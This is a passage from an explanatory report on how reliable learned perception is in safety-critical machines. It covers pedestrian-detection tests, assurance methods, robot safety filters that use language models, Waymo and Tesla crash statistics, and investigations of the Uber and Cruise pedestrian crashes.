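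A second test makes chance a less likely explanation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, also varied the dummy's clothes at 40 km/h in the dark and under two levels of street lighting. According to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), a Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one run. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow when the dummy wore reflective strips that marked its limbs. Human drivers recognize the movement of such strips as a person walking. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, the researcher David Kidd suggests that the moving strips confounded the sensors, but IIHS did not know why. In ISO 21448's terms, IIHS had found a triggering condition but not the insufficiency behind it.

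The Model 3 had a different problem. In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, it warned the driver from 24 to 27 meters away in all five runs but never applied its automatic brakes. It slowed only through regenerative braking, which began when the driver lifted off the accelerator. This left a gap of 14 to 22 centimeters in three runs, but in the other two the car hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. AAA describes the regenerative braking as sufficient to avoid impact, which doesn't fit the two collisions. The perception system had found the dummy in time, so a better detector would not have prevented the collisions. AAA could distinguish a failure to brake from a failure to detect because it recorded warnings and braking as well as impacts.

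The Camry avoided the dummy in all 20 runs. At 95 percent confidence, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent in encounters like these. One of the calculations for the kitchen robot required 150,000 encounters without a miss. AAA used an upright dummy 1.8 meters tall on dry asphalt, so the runs also don't show how the Camry would respond to a crouching person or in rain.

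Older tests suggest that performance in one condition is a poor guide to performance in another. In the first IIHS night ratings, 12 vehicles earned only a basic rating or no credit, although eight of them had earned one of the higher ratings, "superior" or "advanced", in daylight (Claims Journal, 2022). When IIHS had earlier tested eight small SUVs in full darkness, some did much better than others, but no single type of technology explained the difference (IIHS, *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*). A buyer therefore can't infer night performance from a list of sensors.

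Published ratings also give carmakers a reason to improve. For its top award in 2026, IIHS requires crash avoidance systems that are better at preventing pedestrian crashes, and 45 vehicles have qualified so far. But in October 2026, IIHS reported that cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups lag behind passenger vehicles in front crash prevention. Manufacturers can tune a system to a fixed test's dummy, speed and lighting, so AAA's change of clothes was useful partly because it departed from the standard target.

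### People whom detectors miss more often

Children matter most in a home, but the braking tests indicate only roughly how well cars detect them. According to a press report on AAA's 2019 tests, *Aaa study automatic emergency braking pedestrian detection* (2019), cars driving at 20 mph (32 km/h) in daylight hit an adult dummy 60 percent of the time and a child dummy 89 percent of the time. The gap may not be due to size alone, because child tests can also differ in how the dummy appears. In the IIHS daylight version, for example, the child darts out from behind two parked cars, which leaves any system less time to react.

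The IIHS night test has no child scenario because, as IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* explains, few child pedestrians die at night. Leaving children out is sensible for a program meant to prevent as many deaths as possible. A robot maker could not do the same, because children are in kitchens on dark winter evenings.

Abrecht and colleagues trace such gaps to the training data, which contain fewer wheelchair users than people on foot because there are fewer of them on the streets. They also cite experiments with computer-generated images in which a pedestrian's attributes strongly affected whether a detector found them. Developers can add images of rare groups, but this may change how well the network detects everyone else, so they have to repeat the whole test afterward.

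A network's overall miss rate can be low even when it often misses people in a small group. Suppose a test set shows 9,900 people on foot and 100 in wheelchairs, and a network misses 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. Its overall miss rate is 1 percent, but it misses one wheelchair user in five. Abrecht and colleagues recommend evaluating the network separately on slices of the data, such as one group of people. Each slice then needs enough examples. To show with 95 percent confidence that the network misses fewer than 1 wheelchair user in 100, a developer needs to test it on about 300 wheelchair users and have it detect them all. In a dataset with the proportions above, that would mean collecting images of about 30,000 people, so it is more practical to seek out images of wheelchair users.

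A robot maker would likewise need separate counts for crawling infants and for people lying on the kitchen floor, using dummies or volunteers in those positions.

### From a safety requirement to a test

Tests like these are most useful when developers know in advance which result would be good enough. A group at the University of York has developed a method for this called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a road-sign detector. The steps below apply it to a pedestrian detector. The requirement in step 2 comes from *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025), and the other details are illustrative.

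1. **Scope.** Developers state what the detector does in the car, where the car drives and which hazards a wrong output could cause. Here the detector tells the car whether to brake for people at a crossing.
2. **Requirements.** They turn the car's safety requirement into one for the network. When the car is 50 meters from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it, in their correct position, under a stated set of conditions.
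3. **Data.** They specify the images that would teach and test this: people at crossings, photographed from 50 meters, in rain and low sun, with children and wheelchair users among them. They keep the images for the final test apart from the rest.
4. **Training.** They choose and train a network, and justify choices that could affect safety, such as how heavily training penalizes a missed person.
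5. **Verification.** They test the network on images it has not seen, condition by condition.
6. **Deployment.** They check that the requirement still holds in the car, with its real camera, computer and brakes.

At each step, developers fill in a template for part of the argument, and the completed templates form a safety case for the detector. If verification shows that the detector fails in rain, they go back to revise the requirement or collect more images of rain.

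By the stopping formula used earlier, with the same reaction time and braking, a car traveling at 72 km/h can stop within 50 meters. A requirement in this form therefore links the network's required performance to the car's stopping ability.

Testing under a stated set of conditions takes a great deal of work. Shahbeigi and colleagues considered only what can go wrong with a camera, such as a scratched lens, a loose mounting or low light. They listed 22 such factors in five groups and wrote out every plausible combination of states within each group, 252 rows in all. Combining the groups with one another would give about 80 million rows. Their paper is a proposal without test results, and it leaves the choice of the most important rows to future work.

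Their requirement also sets no permitted miss rate, so developers would have to derive one from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. Burton, Hellert and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions*, treat deriving such criteria for a learned function as a separate challenge. They propose combining several methods, during design and in operation, to estimate how well the function performs and to reduce the effect of its weaknesses.

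AMLAS may also suit household robots less well than cars. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for networks that learn from labeled examples, not for generative models such as large language models. Robots increasingly use generative models to interpret scenes, and the next experiments depend on them.

### Robots that turn scene understanding into motion limits

Two research groups have built robots in which a language model identifies what would be dangerous and a conventional controller keeps the robot from doing it. Both use a control barrier function, which gives every position of the robot a safety margin that is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge. The controller lowers the robot's maximum speed toward the edge as the margin shrinks, and otherwise changes the commanded motion as little as possible. In one of the systems, CORE, the speed limit in meters per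 second is a quarter of the distance to the edge in meters, so the robot may approach at 1 meter per second from 4 meters away and not at all once it reaches the edge.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, fitted such a filter to a Franka arm, a common research robot. The system builds a three-dimensional map of the objects on a table from 50 to 200 images, then asks the language model GPT-4o which movements would be unsafe with the object in the robot's hand. When the arm holds a cup of water, it may not tilt the cup or pass above a laptop, and it approaches sensitive objects more slowly. None of these limits apply when it holds a dry sponge.

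A person steered the arm by remote control along 40 trajectories, with its hand either empty or holding one of four objects. With a filter that only prevented collisions, the arm spent 65 percent of the time violating at least one constraint when it carried water near books. With the semantic filter, the arm violated no constraints in any of the 40 trajectories. The filter did not slow people down in a separate bottle-moving task, where they finished 132 runs an hour with it and 120 without it.

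Brunke and colleagues counted violations against the constraints that their own system had inferred, so the count of zero shows that the controller stayed within those constraints. They tested separately whether the system inferred the right constraints, using a set of more than 50 with known answers. The system found 99 percent of the correct constraints, but only 60 percent of those it proposed were correct, so it also forbade harmless movements. The 99 percent is probably optimistic, since they adjusted the wording of their questions until the system did well on a validation set. The scenes were also static apart from the arm and its load, with nobody reaching across the table.

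*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for a robot that moves through a building. Its system, CORE, is given no map and no list of rules. A vision-language model writes simple rules from the camera image, such as that the area around a wet-floor sign is dangerous or that the gap between two traffic cones is closed. A second network finds the sign or the cones in the image. The software then projects the forbidden area onto a floor grid with cells 20 centimeters wide, and the controller keeps the robot out of that area.

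Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE on two kinds of task. In unsafe tasks, the robot's ordinary controller would have taken it into a forbidden area, and CORE had to prevent this. In safe tasks, CORE had to let the robot through. They ran 60 trials in a simulator and 30 in a laboratory on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics.

| System | Where | Unsafe tasks prevented | Safe tasks completed |
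|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | Simulator | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Correct rules supplied in advance | Simulator | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Rules written by a language model before it saw the scene | Simulator | 5 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | Simulator | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| CORE | Spot | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | Spot | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

The comparison supports the claim that the robot has to interpret what its camera sees, since rules written in advance prevented few of the unsafe tasks. The obstacle-avoidance row is less informative, because Ravichandran and colleagues designed the tasks so that avoiding obstacles would not be enough.

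The researchers also traced every failure to its cause. The controller enforced every correct boundary, both in the simulator and on Spot. In the simulator, two of the three failures came from misreading the situation. The vision-language model found the right rule, but too late to stop the robot. On Spot, only one of the four failures came from the model's reading of the scene, which was overcautious and blocked a safe route. Both times that Spot went where it should not have, the system had misidentified an object or put the boundary in the wrong place. Spot's camera gives noisy and patchy distance measurements, so locating things was harder than in simulation. A maker who tested only in the simulator would have focused on how the model reads situations, although most of Spot's failures had other causes.

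The delay in the simulator would be a serious problem in a kitchen. The model that Ravichandran and colleagues chose took 4.1 seconds per answer in their tests, even on a powerful graphics processor. In that time, a hand moving at 1 meter per second would travel about 4 meters. Another model took 26.6 seconds and was less accurate. It was right about unsafe areas in 73 percent of 100 test images, compared with 85 percent for the chosen model.

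CORE has a mathematical guarantee that at least 90 percent of trips will be safe. The proof allows for images in which the model repeatedly fails to detect the same danger, and sets aside a third of the permitted risk for scenes where it can't detect the danger at all. The guarantee holds only if the model's detection rate in use is at least as high as the rate the proof assumes, which was estimated from the 100 images. Spot succeeded in 13 of 15 unsafe tasks, too few trials to confirm or contradict the guarantee. Even if it holds, it allows up to one unsafe trip in ten, which is far too many for a machine that works in a home every day.

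Both filters remove some of the movements the robot would otherwise make. If the language model overlooks the laptop, the Franka arm still has its ordinary collision protection. In the kitchen robot's faster mode, overlooking a person removes the protection, so the same error rate would be more dangerous there than in these experiments. *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (2026) describes a walking robot that also limits what the learned model can do. The model interprets the spoken or written instruction and a separate layer is responsible for moving safely, so developers can replace the model without making the new one responsible for safety.

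### Household hazards in edited photographs

Some dangers in a home depend on details that a robot can easily overlook. Microwaving food, for example, is safe in a ceramic bowl but dangerous in a metal one. In *HomeGuard*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to notice such details before a robot acts. The model first checks whether the instruction is malicious. It then draws boxes around the object the robot will handle and anything nearby that could make the action dangerous, and finally judges the risk.

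To train it, Lu and colleagues built a dataset called HomeSafe, with 10,257 unsafe and 5,710 safe scenes. They used image-editing software to insert hazards, such as a metal bowl in the microwave, into photographs of real rooms. They also made safe counterparts with the same instruction. A model can't score well on such pairs by treating every microwave as dangerous, and because both versions contain edits, traces of editing are less likely to reveal which one is unsafe.

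HomeGuard identified risks more accurately than the models it was built from, by 30.6 percent for the smaller version and 41.7 percent for the larger, and raised fewer false alarms. When Lu and colleagues connected it to a robot planner, the planner's rate of safe task completion on a separate simulated benchmark improved by 16.1 percent. These gains show that making a model look at the relevant objects first helps it recognize hazards. They are not miss rates, and a still photograph can't show whether a robot would have noticed the bowl in time or from where it was standing.

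*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a paired test with real objects. A person asks a robot to move a desk lamp that stands near a glass pitcher at the edge of a table. In one version, the lamp's cord runs through the pitcher's handle, so moving the lamp could pull the pitcher to the floor even if the arm never touches it. In the other, the cord is free and everything else is the same. A robot that moves the lamp the same way both times has either not detected the cord or not predicted its effect on the pitcher.

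## Crash rates of driverless fleets

Testers choose the situations a car faces on a test track, but a driverless fleet faces whatever occurs on its streets. Waymo's cars have driven far enough for statisticians to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers, and the cars do much better on the main measures of injury. It is harder to say how much of that result is due to learned perception, because a crash rate also depends on everything else that helps a car avoid crashes.

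### How analysts make the comparison

Analysts calculate a crash rate by dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven. On its public safety page, Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million driverless miles, or about 182 crashes in 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The rate for human drivers comes from police records and official traffic estimates.

A fleet's crash rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so analysts have to compare it with the rate of crashed vehicles among human drivers, not the rate of crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If analysts used the lower figure, a fleet as safe as human drivers would look nearly twice as dangerous.

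Comparisons with human crash rates also have to match severity. Operators report scrapes that most drivers would not report to the police. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, both vehicles' velocities changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore focuses on three levels that are easier to match: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and serious injury or death.

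Human drivers crash more often in dense districts, so comparisons between them and driverless fleets need to account for place and road type. Waymo uses crash records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and weights each area by its share of the fleet's miles. It can't adjust for time of day the same way because the traffic estimates are annual averages.

The last adjustment is for crashes that drivers never report to police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human benchmark to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which implies a recorded rate of about 2.6. Waymo's own rate is 82 percent below the adjusted benchmark and 74 percent below the recorded rate. The company makes no such adjustment for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

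### The Standing General Order

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Companies must report a crash if the automation was running within 30 seconds of it. The order also covers driver-assistance systems, whose crashes NHTSA lists in a separate file.

In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examine these reports and describe the limits of the data. According to the preprint, companies at first had to report any physical contact. Since 16 June 2025, an amended order has set damage thresholds closer to those for police reports, so raw counts from before and after that date are not comparable.

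The files need a lot of cleaning. Several companies may report the same crash, as Cruise and its owner General Motors did, and a company may file several updates. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 incidents. They then removed those that happened off public roads, under manual driving or without a real crash, which left 736. Operators had redacted at least part of nearly every written account, and some accounts entirely.

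The label "driverless" is unreliable because companies record it differently. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting only crashes marked "none" from 2021 to 2024 would return 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Tow records are also misleading. Only the automated vehicle needed a tow in 791 crashes, and only the other party did in 159, even though the automated vehicle was usually the stationary one. Jang attributes this to fleets recovering any car that can't resume driving, however slight the damage.

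The largest gap is that the order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for companies that volunteer their mileage. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, has warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

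### What Waymo reports

In the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's researchers reported that over 7.1 million miles its cars had 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers. A later paper in the same journal covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo reported 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82 percent fewer with cyclists, 82 percent fewer with motorcyclists, and 96 percent fewer at intersections.

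In December 2025 Waymo claimed 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes and 92 percent fewer pedestrian-injury crashes. Its current figures are 95 and 93 percent. The table gives the counts used for the current figures. The right-hand column gives exact Poisson intervals calculated from those counts, treating the human benchmark as known.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
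|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

The rise from 91 to 95 percent doesn't show that the cars improved, since the 95 percent figure is based on three crashes and its interval includes both values. Those three are only the confirmed cases, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious from the police report and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. If five more crashes were confirmed as serious, the reduction would fall to 86 percent.

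Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its vehicle in traffic. If a Waymo brakes sharply and two cars behind it collide with each other, the comparison leaves out that crash. This is reasonable because police records don't count an untouched vehicle either, but the rate misses any harm Waymo's cars cause this way.

Waymo's safety gains vary by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, and these make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

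### Analyses from outside the company

Teoh and colleagues had no access to Waymo's internal records. They used the federal crash reports, crash databases from three states, federal traffic estimates and Waymo's published mileage. They read every crash account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. The answer was yes or maybe for only 22 percent of the 736 crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

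| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate ÷ human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Only one vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Waymo hits the car ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Waymo is hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

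The first row is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often. The last two rows are inconclusive because the data contain only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes. The evidence of a reduction for people outside vehicles comes mainly from Waymo's own, much larger sample.

The two analyses differ most on San Francisco. The injury crash rates from Teoh and colleagues imply a 76 percent reduction there, while Waymo reports 90 percent, its best result in any city. For all police-reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35 percent.

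Much of the difference lies in the human benchmark. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, or 1.87 after adjusting for unreported crashes. They averaged over the whole urban area, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark toward the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would be 64 percent below 1.87. The weighting is reasonable because dense streets are more dangerous, but it can change the result substantially, and few readers would notice it.

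Teoh and colleagues also could not closely match the roads Waymo's cars used to those human drivers used. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's lower crash rate may therefore be partly due to driving on slower roads.

Critics cited by Infobae object to comparing new cars full of sensors with a human-driven fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, arguing that this mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data help answer the objection about the human-driven fleet. In work with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes the result as 92 percent fewer injury claims than all drivers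 and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the latest cars. Waymo says emergency braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes. Waymo's own largest reductions are at intersections.

Empty seats also lower Waymo's injury figures. Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. Jang found that 66 percent of the human-driver crashes in the comparison involved an injury, compared with 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 44 percent of those in which the automated car was occupied. Empty cars thus explain about 42 percent of the gap in severity. They can't explain why there are fewer crashes, since Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82 percent as injury crashes.

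Jang's analysis doesn't require mileage data, so it covers every operator, but it shows only how the mix of crash types differs between driverless cars and human drivers. A language model sorted the written accounts into federal crash types. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which a car turned across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers.

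Operators write the accounts, and their wording seems to have influenced the model. In 26 crashes, data on where the vehicles touched showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model concluded this in only seven. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end result.

### Other operators

No other driverless fleet has published enough mileage for a comparison like Waymo's. General Motors' Cruise is the main reason not to treat driverless cars as one category. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used the mileage that both companies reported to California's regulator, about 1 million driverless miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise. In San Francisco, where both fleets operated under the same regulators, Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, and Cruise's crashed significantly more often.

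Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes of its driverless cars but had no mileage data to calculate a crash rate. They also found 53 reported Zoox crashes, ten of them police-reportable, but gave no rate for Zoox either.

Tesla's camera-only robotaxis are the closest parallel to a household robot that relies on cameras. In July 2026 the company claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). "Notable" is not one of the severity levels in the crash studies, so the claim can't be compared with their results.

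The Russian-language article *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026) summarizes Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, from October. Tesla reported that its robotaxis had driven about 5 million km by 18 October without an injury crash, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. It estimated that human drivers would have had nine injuries and four airbag crashes over the same distance. If that estimate is right, luck is unlikely to explain the record, because a fleet expected to have nine injury crashes would have none only about once in 8,000 times.

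The benchmark may well be too high for the streets involved. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* describes a service confined to slow streets and parking lots in a limited area. The federal file had 43 crash reports for the robotaxi service, with a median speed before impact of 1 mph. The highest speed was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. Tesla's total of 3.11 million miles also excludes miles driven with a safety monitor on board.

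Tesla's test cars, which have a human driver, appear in the driver-assistance file instead. In September 2026 four of its Cybercabs crashed, one at 53 mph, and two of the crashes caused minor injuries. Tesla redacted the written accounts of all four, so outsiders can't classify them the way Teoh and colleagues classified Waymo's crashes.

The distance is too short to compare rates of serious injury. At Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would average about 0.5 serious-injury crashes in 3.11 million miles, so a fleet no safer than they are would probably have none. The injury record also cannot show how cameras alone compare with Waymo's several kinds of sensor. A fleet with Waymo's injury rate would average about two injury crashes in that distance, and would have none about one time in eight. A record of no injury crashes is therefore consistent with a fleet that is as safe as Waymo's,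 somewhat safer or somewhat less safe, even before allowing for the easier streets.

### What a low crash rate says about perception

Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion even about Waymo. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers had one fatal crash involvement per 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have about six, and the difference would be statistically significant only if Waymo's cars had at most one. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to detect a difference in deaths, so it counts them together with serious injuries.

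The reduction in injuries is well established, at least on the surface streets where Waymo has driven, but several things besides perception contribute to it. Waymo designed its cars not to speed, and they can't drive drunk or look at a phone. A sober, attentive human driver who never sped would also crash less than average, even with mediocre eyesight. The fleet also uses detailed maps, and Waymo credits its remote staff with part of its ability to expand safely. Analysts have cautioned that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Nobody has published a crash rate for the same fleet without one of these supports, so the data can't show how much each contributes.

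Some results depend more directly on perception than others. A car that rarely hits the vehicle ahead must usually have detected it, and a car that injures few pedestrians must have detected most of those in its way. But a crash rate does not give the miss rate that the kitchen robot's maker needs. Suppose Waymo's cars come upon a pedestrian in their path once every 100 miles. Seven injury crashes in 271 million miles would then mean one per 390,000 encounters. If such encounters happen once every 10,000 miles, the rate would be one per 3,900. Waymo's public data include crashes and miles but not encounters, and they omit cases where a car fails to detect a pedestrian who steps back in time.

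The figures also pool many versions of the software. Waymo says it drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that mileage, if an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, one week's count would reveal the change less than a third of the time, but four weeks' count would reveal it more than 80% of the time. A small fleet would need years to detect the same change, and a fault that rarely injures anyone might never show up in the count.

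A fleet can repeat an error of that kind and still have an excellent average safety record. Suppose a fleet meets 50,000 stopped school buses a year, illegally passes one in 100, and injures a child in one of every 10,000 such passes. It would break the law 500 times a year and injure a child about once in 20 years. The fault would barely change the injury rate, but a regulator who knew of the 500 passes would act at once. Waymo's cars have in fact repeatedly broken the law around school buses. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reported that in November 2026 California suspended Waymo's driverless freeway service over what the state called "recurring incursions" into restricted areas. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, so those incidents could not have changed its figures.

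## Crash investigations and recalls

An error that a fleet's cars often repeat but that rarely injures anyone may not show up in the fleet's crash rate. Investigators start from a single event and use the vehicle's data to reconstruct what its sensors registered, how the software interpreted that, and what the car did. This can show where an error arose, but not how often it occurs.

Two federal agencies are mainly responsible for crash investigations and recalls in the United States. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of selected crashes and recommends changes, but cannot enforce them. NHTSA looks for safety defects and can order a recall, although companies usually file one themselves. A recall report has to describe the defect, so it often reveals more about the software than the company's other publications do. The remedy for a robotaxi fleet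 is usually a software update that the company installs on its own cars.

### A pedestrian whose classification kept changing

The most detailed public record concerns the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's sensors and software, was traveling at 45 mph (72 km/h) with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to supervise it.

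The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs the car's approach from its data, which showed no sensor or system failures. Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 meters away.

Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It used the class to assign a goal, such as driving along a lane, and predicted a path from that goal and the object's earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was.

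| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
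| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking from the car's left toward its lane. Her successive positions would have made this clear, but the software ignored the earlier ones each time it reclassified her. When it first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was still about 50 meters away. Braking within Uber's own limits, it could have stopped in about 42 meters.

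In ISO 21448's terms, the unstable classification was a performance insufficiency, and the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions was an insufficiency of specification. The specification was also insufficient because, according to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalkers. The software assigned the goal of crossing only to pedestrians near a crosswalk, so it would not have assigned that goal to Herzberg even if it had classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

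The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such moments, called action suppression, to keep false alarms from making its cars brake hard unnecessarily. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the employee could take over. If the car could no longer avoid the crash after the pause, it would only sound an alert and begin to slow gently. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

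Full braking from the moment the software recognized the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h if the brakes had responded instantly. Uber's limits also prevented this, because they restricted how quickly braking could increase, and full force would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach. The maker of a kitchen robot that keeps stopping for chairs would be tempted to add a similar delay before stopping, which would leave the robot's hand moving for another second when the hazard was real.

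Volvo's emergency braking was off because Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber did this because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing commands from two systems.

In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB named the probable cause as the inattention of the supervisor, who had been looking at her phone. The board found that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its supervisors among the contributing factors. The board therefore placed the probable cause outside the software, although Uber needed a supervisor only because it expected the software to fail.

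Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, removed the pause and left Volvo's braking switched on. In a replay of the recorded sensor data, the new software classified Herzberg correctly at 88 meters and planned to brake more than four seconds before impact. This is weak evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians better, because Uber's engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this case.

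Uber's earlier crash record contained no warning. In the previous 18 months, its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. An Uber car hit something in only two cases: a bent post in a bicycle lane, and a parked car after the operator had swerved.

### A person under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then pulled toward the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 meters) at up to 7 mph before it stopped again.

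Cruise explained the second movement in the recall report it filed with NHTSA the following month, which covered 950 vehicles. Its collision-detection software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and the car was programmed to respond by pulling over out of traffic instead of staying where it was.

Exponent, an engineering firm that worked on the inquiry Cruise commissioned, found that a camera on the car's left side had recorded the woman's legs from the impact until the final stop. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. The woman was injured a second time because the software failed to track her and misread the collision. If it had tracked her or interpreted the collision correctly, the car would probably have stayed still.

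Pulling over after a side collision makes sense when the car has scraped another car, since a vehicle stopped in a traffic lane endangers others. But the software assumed that nobody was under the car because it had detected nobody there, the same mistake as in the kitchen scenario with the toddler behind the island. The car had already stopped, as a minimal risk condition requires, and then moved again to find a better place. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have been aware of an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Zoox's 2025 recall addressed a related weakness, in which the software lost track of a person lying beside a stopped car.

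Household robots will need a rule for what to do after unexpected contact. Staying still until someone checks is often safer than pulling the arm back, which drags the person if the hand has caught their sleeve or hair. Staying still is not safer if the arm is pressing a person against the counter.

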